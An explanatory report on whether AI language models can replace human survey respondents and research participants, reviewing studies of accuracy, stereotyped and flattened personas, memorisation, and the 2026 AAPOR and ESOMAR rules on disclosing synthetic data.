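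*AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2023), a reply to Dillion and colleagues, argues that a model provides a snapshot of moral opinion from some past period. Opinion can change quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s, so Harding and colleagues expect that psychologists will always need human participants. Agnew and colleagues call the same problem value lock-in. Their example is a model trained before 2018, which would not have predicted how social media users' concerns about privacy changed that March. Unlike Harding and colleagues, they think technical progress might solve the problem.

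Frequent retraining and access to news would shorten the delay, but a firm would have to keep asking people to find out whether the updated forecasts match current opinion.

How a model arrives at its answers also affects where its predictions are likely to fail. Nautilus compares an analogue and a digital clock, which show the same time although only the analogue one ticks. Similarly, people say "um" more often before rare words because they need time to find them, but a model could learn to put "um" in the same places without needing the time. The article also describes research by Oh and Linzen on reading. Until 2022, models that predicted the next word better also matched human reading times better. Among more recent models, the better predictors match reading times less well, because they do not share people's limited working memory and so underestimate how hard some sentences are.

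### When people surprise the researchers

In *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) tested models on a survey whose results had surprised the researchers. In the survey, 420 software developers and designers in Silicon Valley answered 25 questions about ethics, politics and their work. In November 2025, the researchers asked five models, including ChatGPT 5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, to produce 420 synthetic respondents each. They later dropped one model, DeepSeek 3.2, because it kept repeating its answers, and added a newer Claude tool in January 2026.

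The models reproduced the developers' demographics and political leanings fairly well. But 74% of the real developers said that, under pressure from their company, they would build a feature that restricted people's freedom, compared with about 30% of the synthetic ones. Centrists were the least concerned about ethical problems among the real developers, and no model reproduced this. The models' results were closer to one another than to the real developers', so agreement between models was again weak evidence that they were right.

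The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many synthetic developers thought that their chief executive's views shaped products, with at most 50% in one place and at least 75% in another. The design also encouraged conventional answers, because the models mostly generated respondents in batches of 30 to 50 instead of answering as one person at a time, and the researchers told ChatGPT to follow "likely patterns".

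Miklian and colleagues also judged the models on findings they had picked out as surprising. They admit that they too had expected most developers to refuse unethical orders, so a human expert might well have failed the same test. The results show that the models shared the expectations of well-informed people. Forecasters normally do, but a survey should be able to prove those expectations wrong.

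Miklian and colleagues suspect that future models will have the same limitation because of how they work. Their evidence cannot establish this, and GPT-4's success with unpublished experiments, described earlier, suggests that models can predict some new results. But Harding and colleagues identify a problem with even quite accurate models. If a model gives a surprising answer to a new moral question, researchers have to ask people the same question to find out whether they would give that answer too or the model reacted to some irrelevant detail of the prompt.

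In an invented example, people defy expectations on 10 of 100 new questions. The model gives the surprising answer on 3 of those 10 and on 9 of the other 90, so 3 of its 12 surprising answers are right. A surprising answer from the model therefore raises the chance of a real surprise from 10% to 25%. That may justify a human study, but it is far from enough to establish how people would answer.

Dillion and colleagues recommend letting synthetic answers shift researchers' beliefs only slightly. Harding and colleagues don't object to this use, but point out that many sources of information can shift beliefs slightly without counting as experimental data.

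### Answers the model may have read

A model may also match human results because they were in its training data. The figure it gives could be accurate, but it would come from the original participants, so a researcher who treated it as a successful replication would be counting the same people twice.

Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings correlated strongly with people's, and they checked whether the model had memorised the scenarios. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, they gave it the beginning of a scenario and compared its continuation with the original text. The two differed, which suggests that GPT-3.5 had not memorised the scenarios word for word. The check cannot rule out that its training data included a paraphrase of the scenarios or a summary of the results.

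Another check is to change a familiar question so that the correct answer changes. Nautilus describes a test based on a puzzle that psychologists give to children. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. Language models answered this correctly, but they also answered "chocolate" when the bag was transparent and Sam could see the popcorn. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, judged cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" morally equivalent to cutting it off "to shave him". Such errors show that a model is relying on superficial features of the text, though they don't prove that it memorised a particular study.

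Memorisation is a reason to distrust particular results, but researchers can rule it out by testing models on studies newer than their training data. They need new studies for each new model, because its training data may include the old ones.

### Speaking about a group and speaking as a member

Much of the text that mentions blind people comes from people who can see, so a model told to answer as a blind person may sound like a sighted person's idea of one. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 human participants and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open-ended questions as themselves, while others imitated a member of a group they did not belong to. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna answered as members of each group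 in July and August 2023. The researchers collected 100 responses per question from each source.

They compared the models' responses with members' own answers and with outsiders' imitations, using six measures based on wording, meaning and the overall position expressed. The table shows how often the models' responses were significantly closer to the imitations, across all four models and six measures.

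| Persona | What is it like to be a member of this group? | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 96% | 31% |
| Person with impaired vision | 75% | 56% |
| Non-binary person | 67% | 67% |

When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. The models also misportrayed women and members of Generation Z on political questions, but did not misportray every group equally. This problem did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive or rewrote text more positively.

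The models' responses also varied less within each group than people's did, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. When the researchers sorted responses into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three of them in 100 attempts. For example, the models often described non-binary people as all having their pronouns ignored, while actual participants described more varied experiences. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its text incoherent, and its responses still varied less than people's on three of four measures.

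Using a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "Black man" often brought the responses closer to those of real Black participants, but it helped less with white personas. Researchers who only want a wider range of ideas may not need demographic identities, because random personas with details such as a pet or a favourite meal produced at least as much variety.

Wang and colleagues argue that both problems will persist as long as developers train models to predict likely words in ordinary online text. The argument is plausible for misportrayal, because such text rarely identifies its author. Data that link people's words to who they are could help, and the interview-based twins described earlier were less stereotyped.

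The argument about flattening is weaker. Wang and colleagues blame the standard training objective, cross-entropy, for rewarding the most likely text. But expected cross-entropy is −Σ *p* log *q*, where *p* is the true probability of each continuation and *q* is the model's, and it is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If 70% of writers continue a sentence one way and 30% another, the best model also assigns 70% and 30%. Flattening is a real fault in the four 2023 models, but training on likely words does not make it inevitable. All four were chatbots with further training, which may have narrowed their answers.

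The training text also leaves out many people. According to Agnew and colleagues, Crockett and Messeri argued in a 2023 reply to Dillion and colleagues that this text reinforces psychology's existing focus on Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet. Better data could reduce this gap, but someone would have to collect them from the people who are left out.

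### If the model were always right

Suppose a future model predicted every new poll to within one point for every group, including polls about last week's events. The objections about memorised results, flattened groups and missed surprises would no longer apply to its forecasts, but some other objections still would.

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed replacing participants with AI. Eight of them cited greater diversity as a benefit, but Agnew and colleagues argue that simulating a group does not include its members. A human participant can refuse to answer, withdraw, complain or report an unethical study, and a synthetic respondent does none of this on her behalf. A digital twin might answer a question that the person it simulates would have refused. This matters more in designing a service for disabled people than in a survey about toothpaste, because taking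 part can give disabled people influence over the service. Agnew and colleagues accept that some communities may not want to take part, but they think researchers should ask them.

Another objection is that synthetic participants could narrow the questions scientists study. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) warns of an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists mistake the questions AI tools can handle for all the questions they could ask. More convincing models could make this worse by encouraging more trust. *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* (Crockett and Messeri, 2025) adds that synthetic participants could entrench narrow research practices while making the findings seem to apply more widely than they do. Researchers check synthetic participants mostly against simple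 computer tasks, so behaviour that is hard to study that way may get even less attention.

A published reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls this critique "correct but incomplete" because language models can also make it easier to study diverse groups of people. The reply is persuasive about AI as a research tool, but it does not defend replacing participants. The danger comes from how scientists use the models, so scientists can address it. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, recommends open models built for specific tasks and continued funding for qualitative research.

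Pew Research Center's objection would hold even if AI predicted people's answers accurately. In the center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, accepts that AI may become better at imitating those answers. But she says the point of polling is that "we ask real people about their views", because polls give the public a voice and let leaders know what hardships people face. A council that only wants to predict a vote could reasonably use the perfect model, but if it has promised to consult residents about the driving charge, it still has to ask them.

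## For which uses is substitution accepted, and under what rules?

Survey researchers broadly accept using synthetic respondents to test a questionnaire before people see it. They are much warier of publishing synthetic answers as public opinion. In June 2026, the leading American association of pollsters ruled that its members should not call such results a poll. Companies sell synthetic respondents for both purposes.

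### Companies, campaigns and universities

*Synthetic data vs. human insights* (Hundrev, 2026) reports that 69% of researchers worldwide told the survey software company Qualtrics they had used synthetic responses in the past year. Qualtrics has an interest in that figure because it offers clients both synthetic and human panels. In another study Hundrev cites, 60% of researchers opposed synthetic samples. Both figures may be right, since a researcher who tests a draft questionnaire on a model counts as a user but may still object to replacing people.

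Several start-ups specialise in simulated people. *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), by the poll-averaging website FiftyPlusOne, mentions Aaru, which was already using AI agents instead of human respondents in election-related work in 2024, and Simile, which raised $100 million in February 2026. A third, Artificial Societies, is the London company behind the benchmark by Chidichimo and colleagues.

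The investment shows that people expect demand for these products, but it is little evidence of their accuracy. In *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents*, the research consultancy NAXION points out that vendors rarely let outsiders test their products. Most independent studies, including Verasight's and the Lithuanian audit, therefore use respondents that the researchers made with a general-purpose model. NAXION considers such tests almost certain to find fault, but doesn't claim that the commercial products are much better. A vendor that believes its product is better could let an independent group test it on unpublished questions.

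Polling firms are entering the market too. YouGov (2026) sells Parallax, in which AI twins answer a client's questions instantly and members of YouGov's human panel validate the answers in 30 minutes. The human check is an advantage over a purely synthetic panel, though people who reply within half an hour may differ from those who take a day. Morris and colleagues report that Gallup has begun researching digital twins. They also estimate that roughly 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts.

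According to Kutzner and colleagues, university researchers use synthetic respondents to pilot studies, test experimental designs, and replace participants who are hard to recruit.

Campaigns can now test messages on simulated focus groups. In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab describes rules he and his colleagues drew up for political parties. Under these rules, a party should not use a simulated group to learn how voters feel or make sense of politics, because the simulation leaves out the silences and embarrassment that make a human group informative. It may use one to help decide what to do, depending on how much damage a wrong answer could cause and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. Using one for internal brainstorming carries little risk, but a party should not use one to decide whether to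 join an alliance.

Novelli prefers synthetic voters that match the statistical make-up of a population without copying any individual. He considers them better than personas invented by a chatbot, and they raise fewer legal problems than digital twins. In the same programme, Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University raises a concern that these rules don't address. She fears that political debate will have something artificial at its core if politicians learn public opinion from AI and repeat it to the public.

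Timing is a further problem for campaigns. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece in a campaign trade magazine, Allen Porter writes that a manager who asks a model what undecided voters thought of last night's debate will get, within minutes, a plausible answer that did not come from any voter.

### The poll that Axios had to correct

In a March 2026 story on maternal health, the news site Axios cited a finding that most people trusted their doctors and nurses. Axios presented the finding as the views of American adults, but it came from a simulation by Aaru. According to Tangermann's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, Axios later added a note that Aaru "is an AI simulation research firm".

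Weatherby and Recht point out in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* that readers could have discovered this by following the story's links. The story itself did not include the information. A methods statement on another website can't prevent this kind of mistake, but a different name for the result might, because journalists usually repeat the name along with the number.

In the same week, FiftyPlusOne found another AI-generated "poll", from the Public Sentiment Institute, and decided not to collect such results. Excluding them from a polling average avoids counting some human answers twice, because a model that has learned from published polls partly repeats them.

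Readers who don't know that a poll was simulated will wrongly think that voters answered it, just as they would with an invented poll. PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* describes a mysterious firm called Median Strategies, which published the fake numbers and then withdrew them. Nobody has shown that those numbers came from a model. Unlike an invented poll, a simulation has a method that others can examine.

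### What the professional codes require

Members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended their code of ethics in June 2026 to deal with AI. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) now defines participants and respondents as human beings. Under the code, researchers must identify any AI-generated cases they include in a study of public opinion. They should not call data created with AI a "poll" or "survey", because those words imply that the data come primarily from people.

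The code also requires researchers to:

- state whether the sample is AI-generated, human or a mixture
- describe how they generated any synthetic responses
- report the number of human responses from each source
- say what AI did and at which steps researchers validated its output.

A firm can therefore still publish an estimate based on 1,000 synthetic respondents. It has to explain that AI produced the answers and report that no people responded, and it can't call the estimate a "poll".

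The rules are less clear for mixed studies. Suppose a firm interviews 500 people and uses predictions for 100,000 others to make the estimate more precise, as in prediction-powered inference. Nearly all the cases come from a model, but the estimate is unbiased only because of the 500 people. The code doesn't specify whether the "primary" source is the one that supplies most of the cases or the one that makes the estimate unbiased. The firm has a good argument for calling the study a survey, provided that it discloses the predictions. The code also uses the word "participants" inconsistently. It defines all participants as human, but tells researchers who mix the two kinds of data to make clear that "not all participants were human".

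AAPOR expects all survey researchers to follow the code, but only its members pledge to do so. Members also promise to correct misrepresentations of their data by clients and sponsors, which would help in a case like the Axios story. AAPOR (2026) has dropped the fixed five-year cycle for reviewing the code, which should make it easier to keep the code up to date with the technology.

A month before the vote, an AAPOR task force gave more detailed advice in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). The task force considers synthetic responses the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, but distinguishes between three ways of using them. The least risky is testing a questionnaire before the survey, which can reveal ambiguous wording or errors that send people to the wrong next question. This is close to the Center for Assessment's advice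 to use AI to choose which exam questions to try on students. Filling in missing answers is riskier, especially for groups with few or no human respondents. Replacing people altogether is the riskiest, and the task force recommends still including at least some human respondents.

Rothschild and colleagues also doubt that synthetic respondents will be most useful where people are hardest to recruit. They suspect that models are least accurate at simulating the populations that cost the most to reach. Ordinary online panels, meanwhile, are still fairly cheap.

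The task force wants researchers to report how many people answered, but advises against reporting the number of AI responses. That number is a poor guide to accuracy, since a firm can generate 10,000 answers as easily as 1,000. For studies that others should be able to reproduce, the task force recommends disclosing the model version, dates, settings and prompts, and urges journals to require this. These details would help other researchers repeat the final analysis. But the checklist does not include the number of other set-ups the researchers tried and abandoned, so it would not reveal the analytic flexibility that Cummins measured.

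Five of the task force's thirteen members also co-wrote a nine-author *Nature* article on the subject, so the conclusions of the task force and the article should not count as independent. Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*, regard the replacement of respondents as a real risk but are not alarmist about it, because survey research has adapted to new technology many times before.

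Market researchers have a separate code, written by their international association ESOMAR and the International Chamber of Commerce. Its 2025 revision was the most substantial in nearly a decade, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *ESOMAR announces major update to the ICC/ESOMAR International Code* (2025). It explicitly covers synthetic data and synthetic personas, which Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026* describes as already shaping the industry.

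Research organisations differ on which uses they accept. Pew Research Center does not simulate public opinion with AI at all, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). NORC's *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* describes promise as well as pitfalls, but argues that human data are still essential. The research agency Verian sees meaningful uses in social research but opposes replacing human voices. Pew and NORC run human panels, so they have a stake in the answer, just as Aaru and Simile do.

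### Matching the evidence to the use

AAPOR requires researchers to disclose how they validated a model's output, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy. In late 2026, several research groups proposed ways to decide how accurate the output has to be. They all reject a single accuracy score, because a synthetic sample can be good enough for one analysis and useless for another.

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, distinguish three properties. Predictive validity means that each synthetic answer is close to the answer of the person it is based on, which matters for filling in missing answers. Distributional validity means that the synthetic answers have the right average, spread and shape. Substantive validity means that the planned analysis gives about the same result with synthetic answers as with human ones. If *A* is the analysis,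 *X* the respondents' characteristics, *Y* their real answers and *Ỹ* the synthetic ones, the requirement is

*A*(*Y*, *X*) ≈ *A*(*Ỹ*, *X*)

A researcher tests this property directly by running the same analysis, such as a comparison of age groups or a ranking of countries, on both the human and the AI answers.

D'Ecclesiis and other university researchers tried this on a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about attitudes to AI. Of the four models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to individual people's answers, but GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes matched the spread of answers better. Conventional machine-learning programs trained on real answers to the same questions predicted individuals best of all, but their answers varied much less than people's did. The best choice therefore depends on whether the aim is to predict individual answers or to reproduce their spread.

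Several models also put age and education groups in roughly the right order on general attitudes to AI, even where they got the average levels wrong. They did less well on attitudes to particular uses of AI at work. The models might have been good enough to show whether older people are more sceptical, but would not have been good enough to estimate the percentage of sceptics.

The benchmark by Chidichimo and colleagues works in a similar way but divides the task more finely, into eleven tests. Researchers choose the ones their analysis depends on. A study that compares personality traits, for example, needs a test of whether the model keeps those traits distinct. The scorecard has no overall pass mark, so a good average can't hide a failure that matters, but a vendor can still decide that a poor result is good enough. Chidichimo and colleagues all work at Artificial Societies, which sells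 the kind of product the benchmark assesses.

### When the question is what people will do

Kutzner and colleagues set a different standard, agreement with what people do rather than what they say in a survey. People tend to overstate what they would pay for something, and their reports of environmentally friendly behaviour correlate only moderately with what they do.

One of their examples is an electricity supplier that wants to know whether a cheaper overnight rate will persuade drivers to charge their electric cars at night. Suppose 60% of drivers say they would switch, but only 25% do. The usual validation compares a synthetic panel with the survey, so a panel that predicts 60% would pass and badly mislead the supplier, while one that correctly predicts 25% would fail.

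Models may be particularly prone to this error because they behave too consistently. In a 2026 study that Kutzner and colleagues cite, simulated respondents' beliefs were almost perfectly linked to their willingness to share content, whereas the link in people was moderate.

To pass, a synthetic panel must predict recorded behaviour that nobody used to build or tune it. It must predict that behaviour at least as well as both the past rate in each demographic group and the same model without a persona. It must also be accurate within each subgroup. For example, tenants without a home charger cannot easily respond to an overnight rate, and an accurate overall average could hide a large error in their predicted behaviour. Where people have also stated their intentions, researchers should check whether the gap between what people say and what they do is as wide in the simulation as in real life.

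Apparently no synthetic panel has yet passed such a test on everyday decisions. Kutzner and colleagues know of behavioural validation only for laboratory tasks and economic games, and people's choices in those games are only moderately related to what they do elsewhere.

Four of the seven authors work at Artificial Societies, so a vendor helped to write a standard that its own industry cannot yet meet. That counts in the framework's favour, but the standard also benefits vendors. If surveys of people are the wrong benchmark, a synthetic panel's failure to match them looks less serious. The argument doesn't help vendors of synthetic opinion polls, though, because Kutzner and colleagues accept that people's own reports are the right target for questions about opinion or experience.

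### One team, two uses

A housing charity is preparing a survey about a scheme that would let tenants carry their deposit from one home to the next. It wants to use synthetic respondents to choose between two wordings of a question, and later to find out what Black tenants think of the scheme. Kutzner and colleagues distinguish exploratory uses, such as checking a question's wording, from substitutive uses, where the model replaces a human sample, and predictive uses, where it forecasts how people will respond. The table applies this distinction to the charity's plans and to a possible later step.

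| What the charity wants to know | Kind of use | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which wording is clearer | Exploratory | The model finds faults that human pilots found in earlier questionnaires |
| Which wording wins more support | Substitutive | Earlier changes in wording moved the model's answers about as they moved people's |
| How many Black tenants support the scheme | Substitutive | The model's figures match Black tenants' own answers to within a limit set in advance |
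| How many tenants will enrol | Predictive | The model predicts enrolment in similar schemes, for each group of tenants |

If the charity only wants to find the clearer wording, it can reasonably start with weak evidence, because real tenants will answer the question afterwards. It can also give each wording to half of the tenants to check the model's choice.

Before a charity relies on a model to choose the more popular of two wordings, perhaps for a leaflet, it needs evidence that the model has made such choices correctly. Suppose the charity has 20 pairs of wordings from earlier surveys, and the model picks the more popular one in 14 of them. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The model doesn't have to predict the overall level of support accurately, because the charity only needs to know the difference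 between the wordings.

When measuring the opinion of Black tenants, only the level matters, and a model's success with wordings is no evidence that it gets the level right. Smith also found digital twins especially error-prone for Black adults, which is a specific reason for doubt.

Suppose the charity will accept an error of up to five points. Even if the synthetic figure is exactly right, a standard equivalence test needs answers from about 860 Black tenants to have an 80% chance of confirming that the error is below five points, assuming that opinion is evenly split. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of only 3.3 points, so the survey needed to check the model would itself give the charity a better answer than the model.

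The charity could avoid this expense by checking the model on questions that Black tenants have already answered, but this check would not reveal the error on the deposit scheme. Calibration with a small human sample would also add little, because the correction would depend on the few Black tenants in that sample. The charity could still use the synthetic figure internally to decide whether the topic deserves a proper survey.

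If the charity published the synthetic figure as part of a larger human survey, AAPOR's code would require it to disclose that it had combined synthetic and human responses, and to explain how it generated the synthetic ones. However, the charity would have to disclose the number of people behind a subgroup estimate only if someone asked, and would then have 30 days to do so. Its report could therefore state that 1,000 tenants took part without saying how many of them were Black.
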